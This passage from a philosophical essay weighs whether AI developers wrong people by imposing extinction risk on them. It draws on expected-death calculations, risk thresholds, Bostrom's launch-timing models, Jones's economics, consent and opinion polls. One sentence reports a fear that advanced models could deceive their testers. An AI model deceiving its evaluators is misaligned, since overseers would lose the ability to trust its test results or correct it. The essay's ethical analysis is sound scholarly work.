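8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 deaths.

Häggström calls these 8,000 expected deaths "an awful lot of corpses" on which to build one product. But he does not rest his case on the calculation, because it multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss. Blaise Pascal used similar reasoning to argue that even a slim chance of eternal happiness makes it worth believing in God. If we always trust such calculations, we can end up basing every decision on remote possibilities. Häggström notes that crossing a street has a minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe,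 much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war, but that is no reason to stay indoors. He thinks the expected deaths should weigh very heavily, but he isn't prepared to say that they settle the matter, or how great a benefit would outweigh them.

His caution seems right, although a 1 in a million risk is still large enough to take seriously, and HSE regulates risks of that size. With forty years left to live, the farmer loses about 21 minutes of expected life from a 1 in a million chance of death. If everyone had forty years left, those minutes would add up to about 320,000 years of life, the same total loss as the 8,000 deaths. A modest improvement in her health care could easily make up for her 21 minutes, but it would be much harder to make up for the three and a half years she loses from a 10% risk.

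Someone who faced a risk of 1 in a million would have a weak complaint, at least on her own behalf. Häggström judges the present risk to be well into double-digit percentages, so he does not need to add up the risks to everyone to reach his conclusion.

### Adding up releases

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote the post *Why am I not terrified of AI?* in 2023, while he was working on safety at OpenAI. In it, he uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his might be as high as 2%.

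Some readers took this for his estimate of the danger. He did separately put the chance that the race to build AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%, but the Faust parameter is a price he would pay. It is also the price of a single bargain, whereas Häggström's example of 35 releases treats it as an allowance for each new model. If every release carries a 2% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* releases is

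1 − 0.98ⁿ.

The total risk is about 18% after ten releases, 51% after 35, and 87% after a hundred. To keep the total over 35 releases to 2%, developers would have to keep the risk from each one to about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700.

The calculation treats the releases as independent, and one can object that they are not. Suppose there is a 2% chance that all models of a certain kind are deadly, and the first release would reveal it. If humanity survives that release, the next 34 models of the same kind add no danger, and the total risk stays at 2%. But companies release new models because the new ones can do more, so surviving one release is weaker evidence that the next is safe. A company deciding whether to release its tenth model also knows that the first nine did not kill everyone. If it still puts the risk at 2%, that estimate already takes the earlier releases into account, and the calculation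 holds without assuming independence.

Accumulation is much less of a problem if each release carries a risk of 1 in a million. About 20,000 such releases would bring the total to 2%, and even a hundred a year would only just reach HSE's limit for the public.

Aaronson's figure raises a different problem for the reply. Faust pledged his own soul, and Aaronson may be willing to accept a 2% chance of his own death in return for knowledge. But a company that acts on his figure accepts that risk on everyone's behalf, including people who care little about the knowledge.

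### Scattered deaths and deaths all at once

Between 1994 and 1999, fires, explosions and carbon monoxide from gas killed about 38 people a year in Great Britain, or about 1 in 1.5 million. Suppose instead that gas never killed people one at a time, but had a 1 in 1.5 million chance each year of killing everyone in the country. Each resident would face the same risk, and the expected number of deaths would still be about 38 a year. Yet the public seems unlikely to regard the two dangers as equivalent.

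Deaths are correlated when one person's death makes another's more likely. In the altered example, the deaths are completely correlated, as they are in human extinction. The table compares two ways of giving each of 8 billion people a 1 in a million chance of death.

| | Independent deaths | Everyone or no one |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| What would almost certainly happen | Between 7,500 and 8,500 people die | Nobody dies |
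| Chance that everyone dies | Practically zero | 1 in a million |

Correlation also undermines the comparison with driving. A careful driver imposes only a tiny risk on each stranger because, if she kills anyone, she will probably kill one person, who could be any of a great many. Suppose she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing one of her town's 100,000 residents during her life. Each resident's chance of dying because of her is then 1 in 100 million. If a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, each resident's chance of dying because of the developer is also 1 in 1,000, however large the population is.

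Hansson explains why expected deaths are a better guide to scattered accidents than to a single catastrophe. If a region expects 300 road deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without, then about a hundred more people will die each year without the rule, because chance evens out over many accidents. The risk of nuclear war or a major ecological threat to human life can't even out this way, even when averaged with many other decisions. The figure of 8,000 expected deaths from a 1 in a million chance of extinction therefore can't match the actual outcome, because either nobody dies or everybody does.

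### Justifying a shared risk to each person

Most contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time without adding them up, so it is unclear whether they can object more strongly to a risk of everyone dying together than to separate risks that give each person the same chance of dying.

In *Contractualism and risk imposition* (2008), the philosopher James Lenman thinks contractualism is in some ways well placed to explain why people can reasonably accept a risk of a harm that nobody may inflict on them directly. But he finds it hard to say what makes a harm direct, because the traditional answer relies on the agent's intentions and is difficult to defend. Intention would not help much with AI anyway, because developers don't intend anyone to die, and neither does a careful driver or a Russian roulette player who hopes the chamber is empty.

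Other contractualists look instead at when people judge the risk. The legal scholar Barbara Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that neither of the usual answers works. If people judge a rule ex ante, by their prospects, each will choose the rule that gives her the best expected result. Since most people's prospects are similar, that will be roughly the rule with the greatest total benefit, so contractualists end up adding benefits together. If people judge it ex post, knowing how they will fare, someone will veto almost any useful activity. For example, a person who knew that building a new bridge would kill her would not agree to it for the sake of easier traffic.

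Fried's argument about the ex ante view assumes that the dangers and gains of an activity are spread fairly evenly. The danger of extinction is spread perfectly evenly, but an Anthropic shareholder stands to gain much more from AI than the farmer does. The risk may therefore be in the shareholder's interest but not the farmer's.

The philosopher Johann Frick defends the ex ante view with a case that *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) examines. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine is certain to save them all but will leave each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, independently of the others, so about a thousand will die. If full health is worth 10 to a child, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0, then the risky vaccine is worth 9.99 to each child on average (0.999 × 10)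 and the safe one 8. Anyone who cared only about one child would choose the risky vaccine for her. Since that is true of every child, Frick concludes that choosing the risky vaccine can be justified to all of them.

Suppose instead that the 0.1% is the chance that the whole batch is flawed and would kill all one million children. Each child's prospects are still worth 9.99, so Frick's argument supports this vaccine just as strongly. If prospects include only a person's own life and health, ex ante justification fails to distinguish scattered deaths from deaths all at once.

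But people care about more than their own survival. If the farmer dies in a road accident, her children can still grow up and harvest the shea trees she planted, whereas if AI kills everyone, her children die too. A 1 in a million chance of dying with everybody is therefore worse for her than the same chance of dying alone. An ex ante contractualist can count this difference as part of her complaint without adding up other people's losses, because it concerns her own prospects.

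The ex post view has a stranger problem if, as Rüger thinks, its defenders should consider how likely people are to end up with serious complaints. Some child is practically certain to die if the failures are independent, but there is a 99.9% chance that no child dies from the batch flaw. The batch flaw then seems less objectionable than the scattered deaths. By the same reasoning, a 1 in a million chance of extinction would be less objectionable than ordinary road traffic, which kills people every day. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. This would give the farmer a complaint even if nobody died, but it would not by itself make a shared risk worse than a scattered one.

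Rüger's main objection to Frick matters less for extinction. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in opaque boxes. You must let him either kill the one hostage in the weakest box or permanently disfigure the other 25. Nobody knows who is in which box, so if you choose the killing, each hostage has a 25 in 26 chance of escaping unharmed. If disfigurement lowers the value of a life from 10 to 9.5, the killing gives each hostage a slightly higher expected value, 9.62 against 9.52. Rüger thinks it is still wrong to sacrifice the person in the weakest box, who is a particular person even though nobody knows which one. Extinction has no hidden victim whose death spares the others, because either everyone lives or everyone dies.

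Frick admits that his view sometimes goes too far. It implies that rescuers should save one trapped miner even if spending the same money on mine safety could prevent about twenty deaths among a thousand others. In such cases, he would let other considerations, such as the much greater loss of life, override the trapped miner's complaint. One could likewise say that extinction is worse than 8,000 scattered deaths because it would end humanity. That may be an excellent reason not to risk extinction, but it is not a complaint that the farmer has on her own behalf, so it better supports the charge that developers act wrongly than the charge that they wrong her.

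### Limits for catastrophes

HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It proposes to treat an accident at a major industrial site that would kill 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit of 1 in 10,000 for each individual is already stricter, so this criterion matters for extinction only if the permitted frequency falls far enough as the death toll rises. If it fell in proportion, the limit for 8 billion deaths would be about 1 in 800 billion a year. HSE doesn't propose any such figure, and it warns that its criterion may not even suit burst dams. But it accepts that some consequences may be "too extreme, however small the likelihood" for society to allow the activity.

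Physicists have argued about limits of this kind. Around 2000, two groups assessed the fear that a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might create a particle of strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. One group used astronomical evidence to put the chance below 1 in 50 million. The physicist Adrian Kent replied in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004) that, with 6 billion people then alive, this bound still allowed up to 120 expected deaths. The other group's most cautious bound allowed 60,000. Kent argued that such bounds were too weak to provide reassurance by themselves. They were upper limits rather than estimates of the actual risk, and physicists also had theoretical reasons to think the disaster impossible.

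Kent calculated that, to be consistent with established radiation policy, the risk of global catastrophe should be no higher than about 1 in 10 billion a year, even if future generations were given no weight. He thought there was a respectable case for a far lower limit. Hubinger's estimate implies an average yearly risk about 100 million times Kent's figure. Even one AI release a year with a 1 in a million risk would be 10,000 times his limit. Kent also proposed that people agree on acceptable bounds before anyone plans a dangerous experiment, and that they include experts with no stake in it. This proposal is harder to reject than his limit, which someone may find too strict for a technology with much larger benefits than a collider.

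AI companies have promised something similar. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them agreed to define thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise developers to leave a margin of safety, estimate both the likelihood and the severity of harm, and involve people outside the company in setting the thresholds. The Seoul commitments let companies define thresholds by estimated risk or by what a model can do, such as how much it could help someone build a biological weapon.

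Capability thresholds are easier to test, and Raman and colleagues note that risk estimates for rare or unprecedented disasters tend to span a very wide range rather than give a clear cutoff. But a capability threshold leaves implicit how much danger the company accepts. A company could meet every threshold it had set without telling the farmer what chance of her death it had judged small enough.

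## The reply that expected benefits outweigh the risk, and the question of consent

A developer that admits the risk is large can still argue that the possible benefits are larger. If it is right, it has the justification that it lacks according to premise 4, and it might even be doing the farmer in Ghana a favour by gambling on her behalf. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked out this argument in detail. His support for it surprised some readers, because his earlier work did much to draw attention to the danger of extinction.

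### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. The sleeping housemate would have been safe if nobody had picked up the gun, but about 170,000 people already die every day, and most people now alive will die within a few decades. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. Without surgery, she can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. Surgery carries a much higher chance of immediate death, but a sensible patient might accept that risk because success would give her many years of better health.

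Bostrom expects that superintelligence, if aligned, would cure diseases and reverse ageing. He supposes that the average person has 40 years left without it. With it, people might keep the roughly 0.07% yearly chance of death that a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country has now. At that rate, they would live about another 1,400 years on average.

Let *x* be the probability that launching superintelligence now kills everyone immediately. Launching it raises life expectancy if

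(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − *x* > 0.029, so *x* must be below about 97%. If medicine improved much less, and success gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. Hubinger's 10% is well below both limits.

The general formula uses yearly chances of death. Someone who faces the same chance *m* every year lives for 1/*m* more years on average. Let *m*₀ be the chance without superintelligence and *m*₁ the chance after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ stand for how good a year of life is in each case. Without a launch, a person can expect *q*₀/*m*₀ of quality-adjusted life. With one, she can expect (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁. The launch improves her prospects if

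*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

If life after the launch were twice as good as life now, the limit would rise from 97.1% to 98.6% in the first case and from 33% to 67% in the second.

### How long to wait

The simple test compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Bostrom then considers launching it later. Waiting gives researchers time to make it safer, but people go on dying in the meantime. He supposes that the risk starts at *p*₀ and that safety work removes a fixed fraction *g* of the remaining risk each year. Writing *r* for −ln(1 − *g*), the best time to wait is

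*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or no time at all if this comes out negative.

Suppose the risk starts at 10% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year. A year's wait then lowers the risk by one percentage point. But a person with a constant yearly chance of death and a life expectancy of 40 more years has a 2.5% chance of dying in that year, so waiting does that person more harm than good. If safety work halved the risk every year, the best wait would be about a year and a half, and the risk at launch would be 3.4%.

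Bostrom then changes his assumptions one at a time. A discount rate of 3% makes each year of life count for 3% less than the year before, which reduces the value of distant centuries far more than that of the next few decades. In the never-or-now test, this alone lowers the limit from 97% to about 44%. A better quality of life after the launch is a reason to launch sooner, but aversion to risk is a reason to wait. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. The table gives some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with each column keeping the assumptions of the one before.

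| Starting risk | Risk removed per year | Basic model | With 3% discounting | Life also twice as good | Mild risk aversion too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years | None | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |

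Very slow safety progress can favour an early launch because waiting achieves little. Very fast progress also shortens the wait, because researchers soon finish most of the work.

In a more elaborate version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have a system powerful enough to launch, because researchers can then study the system itself. On this assumption, the best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If developers can also test how dangerous the system is, they should launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance.

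Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which here means that he counts only the interests of people already alive. He leaves future generations for later work. He also points out that nobody controls the timing of superintelligence and that a pause could backfire, for example by pushing development towards less scrupulous countries or into secret military programmes, or by becoming permanent. He concludes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

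A developer therefore can't cite him as endorsing the present race. His plan depends on stopping at the right moment, but Mills's sources feared that executives would put profits first and that advanced models could deceive their testers.

### Wealth and longer lives

Most of the benefit in Bostrom's argument comes from longer lives. Developers also promise enormous wealth, and Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, examines how much risk of extinction that wealth would justify. Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines a society choosing how long to run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use.

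Whether the expected benefits outweigh the risk depends on how much people value a year of life compared with a year's consumption. In the United States, Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption per person at about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. If another year of AI adds 10% to consumption at a 1% risk of losing everything, the risk is worth taking as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption.

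As people get richer, extra consumption does less for them and staying alive becomes relatively more valuable. The coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, measures how quickly this happens. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption does a person as much good as the last, and the value of a year of life climbs from six times consumption to ten times only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The risk of extinction over those years adds up to about one in three, which is worth taking in this model. If γ is 2, the value of life reaches ten times consumption after consumption has risen by 57%. Society should then switch the AI off after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never switch the AI on, under either value of γ.

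Jones also calculates the highest one-off risk of extinction worth taking.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the yearly death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is above 1, consumption can improve a person's well-being only up to a limit, so even unlimited wealth justifies little risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also reports, for a danger that builds up gradually, that a planner should tolerate very little risk of extinction when γ is above 1, however much AI speeds up growth. The benefit of longer lives has no such limit in Jones's model, because longer lives directly offset the risk of death.

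On these figures, wealth alone would not justify a 10% risk if γ is 2 or more, but halving the death rate would. A developer who relies on expected benefits therefore needs good evidence that its work will greatly extend people's lives, not just make them rich. Jones adds that poor people have more reason to gamble than rich people, because they gain more from extra consumption. This might apply to the farmer, provided the new wealth reaches her. He does not offer the models as an answer to whether society should shut AI down, and he notes that in them the death of 10% of the population is equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, which many people would not accept.

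### Never, now or later

Bostrom's 97% figure compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it, but most critics of the developers don't ask people to give it up forever. Someone who wants developers to wait ten years can agree that superintelligence is like surgery worth having, and still object to having it tonight from a surgeon who admits he has no plan. This critic would weigh how much safer the operation will become against how many people will die before it happens.

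On the second point, Bostrom's basic model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year so that people live another 40 years on average, but most real deaths come in old age. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population, which is a third of the model's rate. The difference matters at the level of risk Hubinger describes. If the risk starts at 10% and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year, launching immediately is optimal under the formula at a death rate of 2.5%, while at 0.8% it is optimal to wait a little over four years, which would bring the risk down to 6.4%.

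A four-year delay would still lead to about 250 million deaths if a successful launch would have prevented all of them. That is a great loss, and people who call for a pause should acknowledge it. But a launch would not prevent all of these deaths, since new treatments take time to reach people. Bostrom himself expects medical advances from AI systems short of superintelligence to need long clinical trials before they save many lives.

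Treatments for ageing might also arrive without superintelligence. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then expose them to no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does at present death rates. A developer that wanted to save lives could therefore put more of its effort into medical AI that does not carry the same danger.

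The argument holds up better if the farmer doubts that a treatment for ageing would ever reach her village. Suppose she has only a 1% chance of getting it after a successful launch, and otherwise lives for her 40 years. Success would then give her 53.6 years on average (0.01 × 1,400 + 0.99 × 40), so launching would raise her life expectancy as long as the risk of death was below about 25%. Even a 1 in 300 chance of treatment would offset a 10% risk of death, because the 1,400 years dominate the calculation. This makes the argument resemble Pascal's wager, since a slim chance of a much longer life outweighs a substantial chance of losing the life she has. Someone who finds that hard to accept has a reason to give less weight to very long lives, as Bostrom does when he allows for risk aversion.

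The simple test also covers only two outcomes of a launch, a long life or death. It leaves out outcomes in which people live longer but wish they had not, as many might if a dictator used superintelligence to dominate everyone for centuries.

### Killing 97% of people to extend the lives of the rest

Bostrom notes that *x* could stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies, as well as for the chance that everyone does. This invites the objection that the simple test would permit an atrocity. Switching on a machine that killed 97% of people, chosen at random, and gave the other 3% another 1,400 years each would pass the test, because it would raise everyone's life expectancy from 40 years to 42 (0.03 × 1,400).

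A 97% chance of extinction is arguably even worse than the machine, which would leave 240 million survivors who could have children and carry on what people now living care about. Anyone who gives even slight weight to humanity's future should therefore prefer the machine. If using the machine is plainly wrong, taking the 97% gamble seems wrong too.

Bostrom could answer that the test covers only life expectancy, so a gamble below the limit is not necessarily acceptable, and that his later models add other considerations. He could also point to a moral difference between killing people deliberately and allowing a dangerous technology to develop. The machine also produces a stark inequality between the dead and the survivors, which a shared gamble does not.

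These answers let Bostrom reject the machine, but they require him to concede that raising everyone's life expectancy is not enough to justify an act. A developer then can't defend its gamble just by showing that the odds are good. The difference between killing and allowing death also helps bystanders more than developers, who would be launching the system themselves. The objection is weaker at lower risks, but it still applies. A machine that killed 10% of people at random to give the rest 1,400 years would also be monstrous, even though many people might accept those odds for themselves.

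Bostrom counts only people already alive. This is less of a weakness here than in a general study of AI policy, because the question is whether developers wrong the people now exposed to the risk. But on the same basis, it would have been permissible for people in 1900 to risk the existence of every later generation for a good enough chance of immortality. And a calculation that covers only the farmer's own life leaves out her concern for her children and any future grandchildren.

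### The old and the young, the ill and the healthy

The average also hides conflicts between people. Suppose the risk is 10% now and safety work removes a fifth of it each year. A healthy young woman has a 0.1% chance of dying from other causes each year, and an old man has a 10% chance. The table shows how likely each is to live through the launch.

| Launch | Risk at launch | Young woman survives it | Old man survives it |
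|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| In one year | 8% | 92% | 83% |
| In five years | 3.3% | 96% | 57% |

Rationally, the young woman should want to wait at least five years, and the old man should want the launch now. Bostrom recognises such conflicts and says that people who are old, ill, poor or miserable generally have more reason to want an early launch. He adds that if society gives extra weight to the interests of the worst off, as many philosophers think it should, that is a further reason for speed.

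Bostrom rejects the objection that an eighty-year-old has already had a full life, while an early launch might deprive a child of hers. He thinks extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because old people now tend to be ill and lonely, which superintelligence might change. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds valued their time so highly that they would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

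But this is evidence that old people have a strong interest in living longer, not that it is acceptable for them to endanger the young to do so. People also care about others. An old man may prefer a later launch for his granddaughter's sake, though Bostrom notes that she may want an earlier one for his.

The farmer is poor and could use the money, but she is young and in much less of a hurry than a dying patient in Accra. A developer that launches early to save the patient takes a risk with the farmer's life that is worse for her than waiting. If the developer compares the launch to surgery, it is operating on both people at a time that suits only the patient.

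### Making a good bet for someone else

A surgeon may not operate on a patient against her will, even if the operation is plainly in her interest. In a 1914 New York case, Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a surgeon who operates without the patient's consent commits an assault. Doctors may operate without consent in an emergency, but not on a competent adult who refuses. A patient may turn down an operation with excellent odds because she fears it, has promised to be at a wedding next week, or has a religious objection.

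The surgery comparison raises the question of consent even more sharply than Russian roulette does. Bostrom analyses whether and when the operation is worth having, but does not discuss who has the right to order it. In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom and to recent writing by Amodei, Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent" and thinks the omission suggests an elitist attitude.

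Häggström also doubts that Bostrom's calculation reflects what people want. If you asked an average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 she would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, he expects she would think you were crazy rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. A defender of the calculation might answer that she is confused about her real interests. Häggström calls this paternalism. He does not reject all paternalism, but he rejects it when pursuing longer lives means accepting a 95% chance that everyone dies.

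That is a guess about what people would say, and people often dislike an unfamiliar idea before they have thought about it. Bostrom's argument might persuade many of them, but this would be a reason to put it to them, not to act as if they had already agreed. A developer also has less claim than most surgeons to decide for others, because it stands to make a great deal of money from going ahead.

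### Why nobody can give everyone a veto

If AI development required everyone's consent, one refusal among eight billion people would be enough to stop it. Häggström reports that Hansson, writing in 2006, thought anything short of a veto should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". But giving everyone a veto would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people, including most of those that have made the world richer.

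This is a serious objection to a veto over all risks, but a weaker one to a veto over very large risks. Letting anyone block a new railway would leave the world much poorer, but few projects besides AI would be affected if people could block only those with a 10% chance of killing them. Even this narrower rule would let one person hold out for a bribe, or refuse because of a false belief about the danger. People would also disagree about which projects were dangerous enough to qualify.

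Häggström suggests that the closest comparison in the literature may be geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate, for instance by spraying reflective particles high into the atmosphere to cool the planet. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong discussed consent to geoengineering in 2016. It raises the same problem as consent to AI. Nobody could opt out, because everyone shares one atmosphere, and someone would be sure to object. Doing nothing is also dangerous, since the planet would keep warming, just as people keep dying without superintelligence. So a single person's veto over geoengineering would impose a risk on everyone who wanted it.

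Consent is more important for AI than for cooling the planet with particles, for two reasons. Engineers could start with a small amount of particles and watch what happened, but humans who lost control of a superintelligence might not get a second attempt. Most people also assume that governments would have to approve a plan to cool the planet, whereas private companies have made most of the decisions about how fast to build AI.

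Häggström wants democratic consent rather than individual consent. In 2025 he thought this would take elections in which campaigns centred on AI risk and voters were well informed about it. In his reply to Bostrom, he asks for the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. The second standard is more demanding in one respect, since no election covers the whole world.

### What people would have agreed to

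A developer might argue that people would consent if they understood the risks and expected benefits. Doctors reason this way about a patient who arrives unconscious and needs an operation to survive. They may operate because they can't ask her, waiting would endanger her, and nearly everyone in her position would want the operation.

None of this carries over easily to the farmer. She is awake, and an interviewer who spoke her language could ask her. If superintelligence would save lives, delaying it a few months to ask people would mean that some die who could have been saved, but developers have not shown that it must arrive within months. They also cannot rely on a near-universal preference, because the young and the old have different interests and people differ in how much risk they will take for a longer life.

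The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is not a contract. If a man would have sold you his painting for $100 on Monday, you may not take it on Tuesday and leave $100 on the table. His willingness to sell on Monday may be evidence that the deal is fair, but it does not bind him. Similarly, evidence that the farmer would accept Bostrom's bargain might show that it was good for her, but not that she had given anyone permission.

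Contractualists ask what people could reasonably reject, and do not claim that anyone has consented. A developer using their method can't dismiss the farmer's complaint by saying that a reasonable person in her place would have agreed, because the dispute is over whether she could reasonably refuse.

Small children add a difficulty for every view that relies on consent. Parents may agree to risky surgery for a child if it is in the child's interest. But a healthy child could wait decades for safer AI, so a parent who agreed to an early launch would probably be doing it for someone else's sake.

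### Whether using AI counts as consent

A developer could say that the many people who use AI products every day have accepted the risks that come with those products. John Locke argued similarly in the seventeenth century that anyone who enjoys the benefits of a country, even by travelling on its roads, tacitly consents to its laws. David Hume replied that a poor man who can't afford to leave has no real choice. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning. Staying on board doesn't mean that the man consents to the captain's authority.

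Hume's reply applies even more strongly to AI. Consent normally requires knowing what one is consenting to and being able to avoid it by refusing. A person who cancels her chatbot subscription remains in just as much danger from superintelligence, so her use of the chatbot is not evidence that she accepts the danger. She agreed to terms about her data and payments, not to a chance of extinction. Most users also do not know what probabilities of extinction developers have given.

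A user who knows about the danger and still pays for the product has at most a slightly weaker complaint than the farmer, since she benefits from the work and helps fund it. Buyers of Anthropic's shares come closest to giving informed consent, because the company's prospectus warned them about catastrophic risks, but they could accept those risks only for themselves.

### What surveys show

American polls in 2025 and 2026 consistently found that most people wanted AI development to slow down, though fewer wanted it to stop. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI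 under human control, while about half said the same of promoting innovation.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) gave a national sample of adults four options for what American AI companies should do. Among respondents, 30% chose stopping the development of powerful AI until experts could evaluate its safety, and 47% chose slowing down. Most (86%) said companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9% said they should not. The poll also found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and that 74% had little or no trust in AI company leaders. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

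The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI between 29 September and 5 October 2025 (*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, 2025). According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% said developers should wait until someone had confirmed that it could be safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the status quo, according to Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Since an advocacy group commissioned the survey, its wording deserves some suspicion, but the later polls by a university and news organisations point in the same direction.

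Other evidence suggests that people worry about extinction without treating it as urgent. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Of these, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Ranking AI low need not mean accepting the risk, though a developer might read it that way. Someone may rank the cost of food above extinction because she thinks politicians can do something about food. Concern also seems to have grown later in the year, after Coxon's resignation.

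These polls are good evidence that Americans have not agreed to the pace of development that the companies have set. They are poor evidence about Bostrom's bargain, because none of the published questions asked people whether they would accept a stated probability of death for a chance of a much longer life. People who say they want AI to be safe may mean that they would accept no risk of extinction, or that they would accept a 1% risk. The polls also covered only the United States, where about 4% of the world's people live, so they are not evidence of what the farmer would accept.

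### The call for public buy-in

The Future of Life Institute published its survey alongside a statement on superintelligence in October 2025. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing it, to stay in place until there was broad scientific consensus that developers would do so "safely and controllably" and also "strong public buy-in". They included five Nobel laureates, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the actor Stephen Fry, as Transformer reports. (The institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.)

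The second condition matters because it treats permission as separate from safety, just as surgery requires a willing patient as well as a competent surgeon. The ban would stay in place if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe but most people still did not want to live with it, or if the public was enthusiastic but scientists thought the technology too dangerous.

But the statement does not specify which public has to agree, how strongly, or how to find out what people think. If 70% of Americans approved, the signatories might call that strong public buy-in, although it would be less than 3% of humanity. A vote after months of debate would count for much more than a telephone poll that gave people ten seconds to consider the question.

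### Whether a majority can consent for those who refuse

Suppose the world held a referendum in which voters heard the best arguments on each side, and 60% chose to go ahead despite a 10% risk of extinction. The farmer voted no. Strictly speaking, the majority has not consented for her, because only she or someone she has authorised can give her consent.

A majority may have the authority to decide without each person's consent. People who share a road have to drive on the same side, and those who are outvoted on which side have good reason to comply if they had an equal say. The world likewise can't both build superintelligence and not build it. Whichever policy people choose will bind some who reject it, including patients who wanted to take the chance.

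Democracies also limit what majorities may do to individuals. Nine people may not vote to take the tenth person's kidney, even if it would save two of them. Suppose two passengers in Häggström's taxi vote to jump the bridge and the third refuses. The driver should still wait, because the other two aren't entitled to risk her life to save five minutes. But her complaint would be much weaker if the car were on fire and jumping were the only way to reach help.

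Bostrom in effect thinks the car is on fire, since everyone in it will die if nothing changes. For the patient in Accra, this is close to the truth. For the farmer, the fire is very slow, and she could wait ten years for a safer crossing with little danger to herself. The patient has a strong claim to other people's help, but normally no right to have them risk their lives. A dying man may not make his neighbours take a 10% risk of death so that a company can develop a drug for him. He could reasonably object, though, if they blocked the drug over a one-in-a-million risk.

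A majority vote would therefore do more to justify development when the risk is low than when it is high. It would also answer the farmer's complaint that she is at the mercy of a few companies, because she would have as much control over the decision as anyone else. But if she has a right against a high risk of death, her neighbours can't vote it away, and the developers would need to show that waiting was nearly as dangerous for her as going ahead.

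## The reply that the probabilities are unsettled

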